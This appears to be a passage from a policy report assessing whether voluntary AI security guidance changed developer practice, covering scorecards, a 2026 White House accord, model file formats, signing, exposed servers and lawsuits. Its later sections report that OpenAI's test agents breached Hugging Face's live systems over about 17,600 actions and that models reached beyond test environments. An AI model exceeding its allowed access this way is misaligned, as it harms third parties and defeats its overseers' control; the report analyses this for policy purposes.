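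OpenAI's results show how much a company's documents can differ from how its reporting channel works in practice. OpenAI scored 12 out of 20 in the practical test, then got both points for this promise ten months later in the study by Wang and colleagues. It may have improved in between, but that study's indicators were also easier to satisfy. They required the company to have a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that included AI systems, but didn't require anyone to check whether the company answered reports.

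The promise was worded loosely enough to allow weak bug bounty schemes. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, from theirs. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies, told Transformer that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

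At least one of these schemes has since broadened. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks. The White House promise may have contributed, but so may public criticism, new laws or the growing abilities of Meta's models. Repeating the 2024 test would be easy and would show whether the channels themselves work better.

### Later scorecards

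The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence on 37 indicators and graded the companies in six areas. One area is safety frameworks, the documents in which a developer says which dangers it will watch for and how it will respond.

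| Company | Made the 2023 White House commitments | Safety framework | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | No | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D |
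| Mistral | No | F | F | Not graded |

All four companies that made the White House commitments rank above all five that didn't. The earlier study lacked this comparison with non-signers, but it is a poor one. The index gives credit for joining other voluntary schemes and for answering the institute's own questionnaire, so companies that like to make public commitments will score well almost automatically. All four signers answered the questionnaire, but only Z.ai did among the other five. Three of those five are also Chinese and had no obvious reason to make promises to the US government.

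Changes in the grades are hard to interpret too. The institute added two indicators on harm and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel, so a company's grade could have dropped without the company changing anything. xAI also stopped answering the questionnaire, so the reviewers had less evidence about it.

The index has no newer figure to replace the 17% for protecting weights. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies rarely disclose what they spend on this protection, so the index instead examines how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Those assessments don't show how well a developer protects its weights, because it could carefully test whether its model can break into other people's computers while leaving its own computers poorly defended.

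Some of the movement the index does find is backwards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have built a lasting replacement. These promises aren't security guidance, but their weakening fits the economic account of voluntary measures. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole cost and may lose its lead to competitors, whereas a bug bounty is cheap to keep.

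The same companies, along with xAI, published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe. The timing suggests the prospect of binding rules had some influence. But the reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

### Tracing influence through documents

Citations in these frameworks could be more direct evidence of the guidance's influence than grades are. A developer that cites official guidance has at least heard of it. But a company may add the citation to a policy it already had, so dates and arbitrary details that the policy shares with the guidance are better evidence.

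Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 uses RAND's security levels to express how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. This is good evidence that an outside text shaped a developer's written policy, since Google would hardly have invented the same scale by chance. However, RAND isn't a government agency, and choosing a target level doesn't show that engineers have reached it.

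Official texts overlap, which makes the influence of any one of them harder to isolate. Wang and colleagues note that protection of model weights also appears in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, in guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and in a 2025 executive order. A developer that reports limiting access to its weights could be responding to any of these, or to none. Some developers were also ahead of the agencies. In July 2023, Anthropic publicly recommended NIST's framework for secure software development to other AI companies, four months before the release of the 2023 Guidelines, which Anthropic helped to write. A match between Anthropic's practices and the Guidelines is therefore very weak evidence that it learned those practices from them.

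Voluntary promises look more effective in the case of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies, including these two, promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris the following February. Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in February 2025.

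Four companies probably would not have finished in the same month without a shared deadline. The promise was specific and dated, and anyone could see who had missed it. But the promise required only a document, and each company could largely choose what went in it. Some frameworks later received low grades, which suggests that companies can meet such a deadline without making difficult commitments.

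Industry bodies may pass on official ideas in a more usable form. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out the frameworks, partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. An engineer who follows one of those reports may be acting on a government's request without having read it, and a search for citations of official guidance would miss that influence.

### The White House accord of September 2026

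On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a new set of promises with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
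- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. In Mascellino's account, none of the four layers mentions the theft of model weights, which the 2023 commitments covered.

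Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord also isn't really government guidance, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials helped to shape the text. Companies that write their own promises are likely to choose ones they expect to keep.

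The original text had no timetable. In December the companies agreed on one with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The dates make some of the promises easier to check.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team, but not how much authority it has |
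| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one, but not what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company or its auditor publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | Whether the company reports a meeting |

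Only the roadmap has to be public for a company to keep its word. The promise about the board is the weakest, because a company can keep it by aiming to hold a meeting, even if no meeting takes place. Judging by what happened before the Paris summit, most of the six companies will probably have produced something by the end of December. That would be evidence that a promise with a deadline can lead to documents and appointments, but it would be little evidence of how securely the companies build their systems.

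Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and allow the public to verify the results. The accord is better suited to its companies than the 2023 commitments were, since it names companies that train and release frontier models. It is more precise about dates than about content, because each company can set its own minimum standards. Public verification depends almost entirely on the auditors.

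An auditor could solve the secrecy problem by inspecting defences that the company can't safely describe in public, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly to protect careful firms from cheaper and less thorough competitors. The auditor would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose one that asks few questions. On paper, the accord's audits go further than Responsible Care's certification did, since the auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, not just whether the company has a system for managing them.

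Officials could help by asking to see the auditors' findings, but CISA, the agency with the most experience of voluntary security promises, may not be involved. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) reported in October that CISA had no visible role in the task force.

Microsoft and Amazon provide a small comparison group because neither signed the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch at which the other companies agreed to it. Both companies had scored higher than Nvidia on the 2023 commitments, so poor disclosure probably wasn't why they didn't sign. If they also hire outside auditors and publish roadmaps by the end of January, the accord may have added little to what large developers were already planning, or it may have set a standard that non-signers felt they had to match. Records of when each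 company began looking for an auditor would help show which explanation is right.

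## AI systems and incidents observed in use

A developer can score well on a scorecard by describing a practice that its engineers haven't adopted. For a few practices, researchers can check adoption directly by scanning the many AI models, servers and pieces of code that anyone can access on the internet. Most of these belong to publishers of downloadable models and to firms that build on them. Researchers can't scan frontier developers' internal systems this way, so the best public evidence about those systems comes from incidents.

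Researchers have measured four practices that correspond to official advice. Some match only loosely, because the advice names a general topic and researchers have to choose what to count. The 2023 Guidelines' introduction, reproduced in dig.watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development*, also advises developers to follow established cyber security practice, which covers logins and secret keys.

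| Practice | Closest passage in the guidance |
|---|---|
| Sharing models in files that can't run code | 2023 Guidelines: choosing a model (secure design) and dealing with suppliers (secure development) |
| Signing models | UK code: the "shall" provision on cryptographic hashes |
| Requiring a login on servers and tool connections | 2023 Guidelines: protecting the infrastructure (secure deployment) |
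| Keeping secret keys out of public code | 2023 Guidelines, introduction: systems should "work without revealing sensitive data to unauthorised parties" |

### Safer files for sharing models

Developers publish models on sites such as Hugging Face, the largest of its kind. Many saved them with pickle, a Python format that stores a model's weights along with instructions for rebuilding it. Opening a pickle file runs those instructions, so a malicious file can take over the computer. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, an alternative that stores the weights and a short description of them but no instructions.

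*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked the file formats in popular Hugging Face repositories, the folders in which developers publish models. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only in that format. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle files had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion in two years. However, about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered a safe format, safetensors, and many users may have downloaded that instead.

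Pickle files appear to be much less common in newer models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM were among the publishers still using them.

Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, so the two percentages don't show that the share fell from 44.9% to 9.3%. If half of today's popular repositories were new and the older half had not changed since 2025, the overall share would be (9.3 + 44.9) ÷ 2 = 27.1%.

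### Why the format changed

Government advice, publicity about attacks and Hugging Face's own decisions could each explain the move to safetensors. The dates help to judge between them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Researchers are already publicising the dangers of pickle |
| September 2022 | Hugging Face releases safetensors |
| November 2022 | Developers start using Hugging Face's tool for converting older models |
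| 2023 | Safetensors becomes the default format |
| November 2023 | The NCSC and CISA publish the Guidelines |
| February 2024 | A security company publishes an attack on the conversion tool |
| January 2025 | DSIT publishes the UK code |

The Guidelines can't have started the move from pickle to safetensors, since they came out 14 months after safetensors did. Warnings alone don't explain the move either, because developers kept using pickle through more than a decade of them. But the warnings probably influenced Hugging Face, whose engineers cited the danger of pickle files when developers asked why they should switch.

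The best evidence for Hugging Face's influence comes from *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. Developers had made 418 changes that added safetensors files, and in 95.7% of these they had simply accepted a file prepared by Hugging Face's tool. Nearly a third of the changes, about 130, happened on 27 March 2024. Advice published months earlier is unlikely to have prompted so many changes on one day. Casey and colleagues suspect that Hugging Face had just released a new version of the tool in response to the published attack, but they found no confirmation.

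Only about 18 of the changes did not come from the tool. Most of these were made after the Guidelines appeared in November 2023, but they are too few to tell whether the Guidelines had any effect, and safetensors also became the default that year.

Most developers who were asked to accept a safetensors conversion did nothing. Across the whole site, the conversion tool had sent requests to 35,094 repositories, and 83.5% of its requests were still open. Some developers had reason to hesitate, because a few converted models failed to load or performed worse. Among the older repositories that did add safetensors, 98.7% also kept the original files. One developer wrote that the new format was more for faster loading than for security.

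We would expect this if the default were the main cause. New models use safetensors because the standard software saves models in that format by default, while old models change format only when someone converts them. Shopify's default password length spread to its shops in much the same way.

This explanation still has gaps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) dates the default only to the year. It also found safetensors in just 6.6% of models released with weights, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts, even though it covers the whole site and they cover popular repositories. A better test would compare software libraries that changed their default at different times. If the default is the cause, models made with each library should change format soon after that library changed its default.

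Official advice may later have had some influence through the rules of large platforms. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's connection to Microsoft's Azure cloud requires safetensors and a security scan before a customer can import a model. The companies' records of why they set that rule would be better evidence of the guidance's influence than another count of files.

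Safe defaults also have limits. PyTorch, the main software for building models, introduced a restricted loader for pickle files in November 2022 and made it the default about two years later. Kellas and colleagues tested 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that the restricted loader would not open. Some libraries turn the restricted loader off so that their models still work.

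### Signed models

A digital signature does what a cryptographic hash does and also ties the file to whoever holds the signing key, so an impostor can't simply publish a new file with a new hash. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software.

| Site | Policy on signing | Items signed in 2023 | Share of signatures that were valid |
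|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | Mandatory since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python software) | Played down from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | None stated | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Hugging Face had 296 valid signatures among about two million changes to models, or one in 6,800. The comparison with Maven Central isn't exact, because a signature on Hugging Face covers one change to a repository and not the whole model. Even so, the gap between 0.1% and 97.1% is hard to explain without Maven Central's rule. The rule was less effective at making people sign correctly, since more than a quarter of the signatures on Maven Central failed the check. Docker Hub's signing tool prevented such mistakes, but hardly anyone used it.

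Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked for increases in signing after government publications, including a NIST paper in 2018, CISA guidance in April 2021 and a presidential order the following month. They found no discernible effect from these or from well-known attacks. This is fairly weak evidence about AI. They left Hugging Face out of the statistical tests because it had so few signatures, and they judged the government publications mainly from graphs. They also assumed that any effect would appear within six months, so they could have missed a slower one.

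Signing a model has become easier since 2023. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a signing tool (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). NVIDIA says it now signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue as part of publishing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Kaggle site automatically signed models when developers uploaded them. The share of signed models is therefore probably higher than in 2023. Industry engineers led this work, and the platform again signs the model for the developer.

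Signatures protect users only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that software that downloads models for use on servers still leaves the check to the operator. Many people also run compressed copies of models, often made by someone other than the original developer, and the developer's signature doesn't cover those copies.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file and confirm that it came from the original. This is partly because the file format has no place to record some of this information. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing details for four repositories, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tried. Even if a developer published the hashes that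 the UK code calls for, many users would still have no way to check what they run.

### Servers and tools without a login

Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own computer or server, has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but a common way of installing it on servers can open it to the internet. Strangers can then use the owner's computing power and delete models.

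Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year. They found 10,473 in February 2025 and 16,059 in February 2026, 53.3% more. Nobody knows how many Ollama servers are hidden from such scans, so the increase doesn't show that owners became more careless; if the total number of servers doubled, the share left open fell.

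Xu and colleagues used the scans to identify servers running versions that predated the repair for each of five known security flaws. By the end of the study, owners had updated between 0.43% and 2.90% of these servers, depending on the flaw. Yet for one of the flaws, the share of all open servers with an old version fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. Some owners may have updated and moved to a new internet address at the same time, which the study would count as a disappearance. Still, someone who looked only at the overall share might wrongly conclude that security advice had led many owners to update.

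Many of the servers that connect AI models to outside tools and data also require no login. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% required no login, 29.00% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth, which lets people sign in through an account they already have.

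*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, but this includes servers protected by a fixed key. The equivalent figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines the 40.55% of servers with no authentication and the 29.00% with a fixed key.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues checked were tests or demonstrations and didn't seem to hold sensitive data, so a missing login is not always a failure. But one, a company's internal system, exposed more than 5,000 records with customers' names and contact details. Servers with logins had problems too, and all 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could test fully had at least one flaw.

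Anthropic helped write the 2023 Guidelines, but a year later the first version of its protocol did not require logins on remote servers. The company had designed it mainly for connecting tools on a user's own computer, where a login matters less. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the required method for logins over the web. A developer can thus know the general advice and still release a product without the protection, particularly if people later use it in ways the developer didn't plan for. Repeated scans that separated servers by age could show whether the revision made a difference.

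### Secret keys in public code

Programs often use a secret key to identify themselves to a paid service, such as a company's AI model. Anyone who finds the key can run up charges or read data in the owner's name. Programmers sometimes write the key into their code and then publish the code.

*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports 2,934 different keys and other access tokens in the published code of 3,209 apps on Hugging Face. Hugging Face already scans for such leaks but had missed many of these. Calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of apps that use a key and keep it hidden.

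Programmers were leaking secret keys long before AI apps existed. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked keys, and some of the keys it counts no longer work. Part of the increase may also reflect growth in the amount of public code. The advice not to publish keys is already specific and easy to follow, so unclear advice is probably not the cause. Leaks are usually oversights, and a program that blocks uploads containing keys should prevent more of them than another reminder would.

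### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had breached the systems that run its live service (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their cybersecurity abilities. Hugging Face reconstructed what the agents had done, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated separately. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

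The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues that AI companies already had the advice they needed. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, write that large companies neglected basic precautions when testing AI systems connected to the internet, and that poor monitoring kept developers from noticing most of the resulting incidents until long afterwards. They think long-standing best practices would probably have prevented the breaches. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) similarly think familiar security measures can largely control the danger.

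Published advice covered these weaknesses in general terms. The 2023 Guidelines deal with protecting infrastructure, logging and monitoring, and OpenAI contributed to them, so it must have known that monitoring mattered. But the EFF is describing several companies, and its argument doesn't establish which precaution would have stopped this break-in. The Guidelines were also written mainly for firms that build products on someone else's model, rather than for a developer whose own agents might attack a third party during a test. In October, the US agencies published practices for incidents during training and evaluation, evidently because they thought developers needed more specific advice.

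The old advice may also have covered the right things but set too low a standard for protecting them. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, writes that most weaknesses in recent incidents "were not exotic" and included everyday configuration mistakes. The agents' persistence was new. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour.

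If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way in, an attacker who gives up after 100 attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, while one who makes 17,600 succeeds about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and many of the agents' actions weren't attempts to break in, so the true numbers would differ. But a company could follow the usual advice well enough to discourage a human attacker and still be an easy target for agents.

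A case report like this can show that advice was available and did not prevent the harm, but not how often the same advice prevents harm elsewhere, because investigators rarely examine companies that avoid a break-in.

| | If the advice works | If the advice does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that follow it | 100, with 2 break-ins (2%) | 50, with 2 break-ins (4%) |
| Companies that ignore it | 100, with 6 break-ins (6%) | 150, with 6 break-ins (4%) |
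| Break-ins at companies that ignored it | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Investigators who studied only the eight break-ins would find in both cases that three-quarters of the victims had ignored the advice. To tell the cases apart, they would need to know how many of the other companies also ignored it. Internet scans can provide that number for open servers, but nobody has it for the environments where frontier developers test their agents. Security advice is also so extensive that, after a break-in, an investigator can nearly always find a recommendation the victim neglected.

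The break-in will also make the October practices harder to evaluate. If developers monitor their tests more closely in 2027, they may be following the practices, or they may just want to avoid being responsible for the next attack. Dated records of changes developers made between July and October would help, because the practices can't have caused those changes.

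## Contracts, standards and laws that make the advice binding

No law penalised OpenAI for falling short of the 2023 Guidelines, but California is now suing it, partly over promises the company made about its own security. Advice can gain legal force when a standards body turns it into a standard that a later law relies on, when a customer copies it into a contract, or when a court uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Some of these changes are good tests of whether non-binding guidance affects developers, because the text stays nearly the same while the penalty for ignoring it changes.

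### From the Guidelines to a European standard

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned DSIT's AI code into a technical specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), published in April 2025. In January 2026 ETSI (2026) announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, with the same number of principles and phases as the code. The standard builds on both the 2023 Guidelines and the code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards organisations reviewed and approved the standard, but not the specification, as the civil society project CADE explains.

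The advice took about 26 months to become a European standard, but companies are still free to ignore it. A European standard gains legal weight when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal in support of a particular law. Regulators then presume that a company meeting the standard also meets the matching parts of that law. Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists no directive or regulation, which suggests that no EU law relies on it yet.

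Britain's code for connected devices took a similar route through a European standard, and the law followed the code by about five and a half years. At that pace, parts of the AI code would become compulsory in mid-2030. The device law adopted only three of the code's 13 guidelines, covering default passwords, disclosure policies and how long a product will get security updates. An outsider can check all three fairly easily. If Parliament chose from the AI code in the same way, it would probably start with disclosure policies and cryptographic hashes, and leave the protection of model weights for later.

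### Software suppliers that had to sign

A government can impose requirements on its suppliers faster than it can pass a law. After attackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software many US agencies used, a presidential order of May 2021 called for secure development practices at the government's software suppliers. The practices came from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and the NCSC and CISA later aligned their AI Guidelines with that framework. In September 2022 the White House told agencies to collect a signed statement from each supplier confirming that it followed the practices. The White House approved the form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

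The statement was a self-attestation, meaning the supplier vouched for itself. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) reports on a meeting of US government staff, where participants found the self-attestation hard to apply because NIST's framework gives guidelines rather than a checklist of concrete requirements. Contractors had trouble getting their own suppliers to comply, some of whom asked for extra money. Some companies published their source code to avoid having to sign. Participants also doubted that any agency had the staff to enforce the rule.

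*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that a presidential order expanded the scheme in early 2025 and another withdrew the expansion later that year. The Trump administration also dropped a plan to write the form into the government's purchasing regulations. Many companies took this as a sign that the administration disliked the scheme, according to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 23 January 2026 the White House budget director cancelled the requirement. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form or refer suppliers to NIST's framework. The framework, which had become a condition of sale, is therefore advice again unless an agency chooses to require it.

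In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode, disputes the claim that the attestation form was burdensome. Lipner points out that suppliers had to state that they followed the practices but did not have to document how. They could also use the same form for every agency, whereas each agency may now ask them different questions.

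Lipner writes in defence of the form that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's framework already. This suggests that the form placed little burden on those suppliers, but also that signing it changed only their paperwork. The form could still have changed practice at weaker suppliers, but neither Vought nor Lipner cites a measurement of that.

The rule's cancellation offers a chance for a before-and-after comparison. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), which came out four months before the rule ended, reports interviews with software practitioners about the security tasks their organisations had adopted. If researchers repeated the interviews and found that government suppliers had dropped practices that other companies kept, that would be good evidence that the suppliers had followed those practices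 because of the rule.

### Defence contractors: declared and checked security

The US Defense Department has required suppliers to follow NIST's advice for longer, and its staff have inspected some of the results. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 contains 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on a contractor's systems. The department has required contractors to apply them since 2016, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

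For years, the Department of Defense (DoD) mostly took contractors' word that they met the security requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) found that contracting officers had not verified compliance for a group of contractors. Five of these contractors had no automatic controls on removable storage such as USB drives, and one had never written an incident response plan. A 2020 rule made officers check that new contractors had assessed themselves. But the clause itself, *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), gives the resulting score a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor produced it.

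Inspections gave poor results. Defense Department experts assessed 220 contractors over about three years, and three-quarters failed to implement all the baseline controls and had to agree to a repair plan, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. That sounds worse than it may have been, because one gap is enough to fail. If a contractor had a 99% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 110 would be

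0.99¹¹⁰ = 33%.

So a pass rate of one in four doesn't by itself show whether contractors met nearly everything or very little.

Contractors' own scores suggest the gaps are large. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports on a survey of 302 contractors, commissioned by the compliance company CyberSheath, in which the average score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. An average loss of 59 points means the average contractor missed at least 12 requirements, about ten years after the duty began.

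A contractor's declared score can be far from a checked one. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant it had hired told it the next year that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct the record until after it had received a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government. Prosecutors pursue the worst cases, so a gap of 246 points is not typical.

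Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), many contractors with defence-related information would have had to pass an outside audit every three years instead of being trusted to comply. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Defense Department had no documented plan for a shortage of private auditors. The risk was real, because README reported that officials had earlier estimated that about 40,000 companies would need an audit, or roughly 13,000 a year. The Trump administration suspended the outside audits in July 2026, four months before they were due to start.

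The prospect of audits may already have had an effect. In the May survey, only 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier. They may have looked at their systems more carefully because an auditor was coming, and found that they had scored themselves too generously. If so, the scores became more accurate. Because of the suspension, nobody will soon be able to check this by comparing thousands of declared scores with audited ones.

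AI developers that sell to the Defense Department may have to meet the same requirements, but these apply to systems that hold government information. A developer could keep that information on a separate, well-defended system and train its models elsewhere, in which case the contract would not protect the model weights.

### Reasonable care in court

Someone harmed by a company's poor security can sue for negligence, and the court must decide whether the company took reasonable care. American courts often use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, a company is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost it less than the harm the precaution was expected to prevent, including harm to others.

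The made-up supplier from earlier would fail this test, because the court would compare the £1.0m cost of the measure with the £2.6m it would save everyone, not just the £0.6m it would save the supplier. A lawsuit can therefore, in principle, make the supplier count other people's losses, which advice alone does not do. But victims have to discover the break-in, trace their loss to it and show that the missing measure would have prevented it.

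Guidance helps a person suing a company, because it is evidence that the danger was known and a remedy existed. The company can't always defend itself by showing that its competitors were no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although the industry had not generally adopted radios.

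Two data security cases show how the wording of advice can matter. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole customers' card details. Wyndham argued that it had not been given fair notice of what the law required. In 2015 an appeals court rejected this argument, partly because the FTC had published a non-binding guidebook that advised against many of the practices in the case. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. A general goal such as protecting an AI model would be open to the same objection if an agency tried to enforce it word for word.

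Some US states give legal protection to companies that follow published frameworks. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to one of several listed frameworks, which include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-171. Utah has a similar law, and Connecticut protects such companies from punitive damages. A Texas law in force since January 2026 applies the idea to AI. It mostly bans certain harmful uses, but a company can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI.

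These laws leave the frameworks voluntary but make following them more valuable, though perhaps only slightly. If a company has a 2% yearly chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $5m, and following the framework would defeat half of such suits, the defence is worth $50,000 a year. That might cover the cost of documenting an existing programme, but not of building one. Researchers could compare uptake in Ohio and neighbouring states before and after 2018, though companies that operate across the country would make any difference harder to detect.

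### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community.

The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares OpenAI's conduct with the company's own statements and names no government guidance. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that the company broke its internal policies and ignored signs that agents had escaped. If the court agrees, OpenAI will face a penalty for breaking a promise that carried none when the company made it.

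Published advice could be more useful for the nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on any promise. The state's lawyers could cite the 2023 Guidelines, to which OpenAI contributed, as evidence that the company knew of the precautions it allegedly neglected.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The tugboat owners' case shows that a court can find a whole industry careless, although that was a negligence case and the claims against OpenAI are different.

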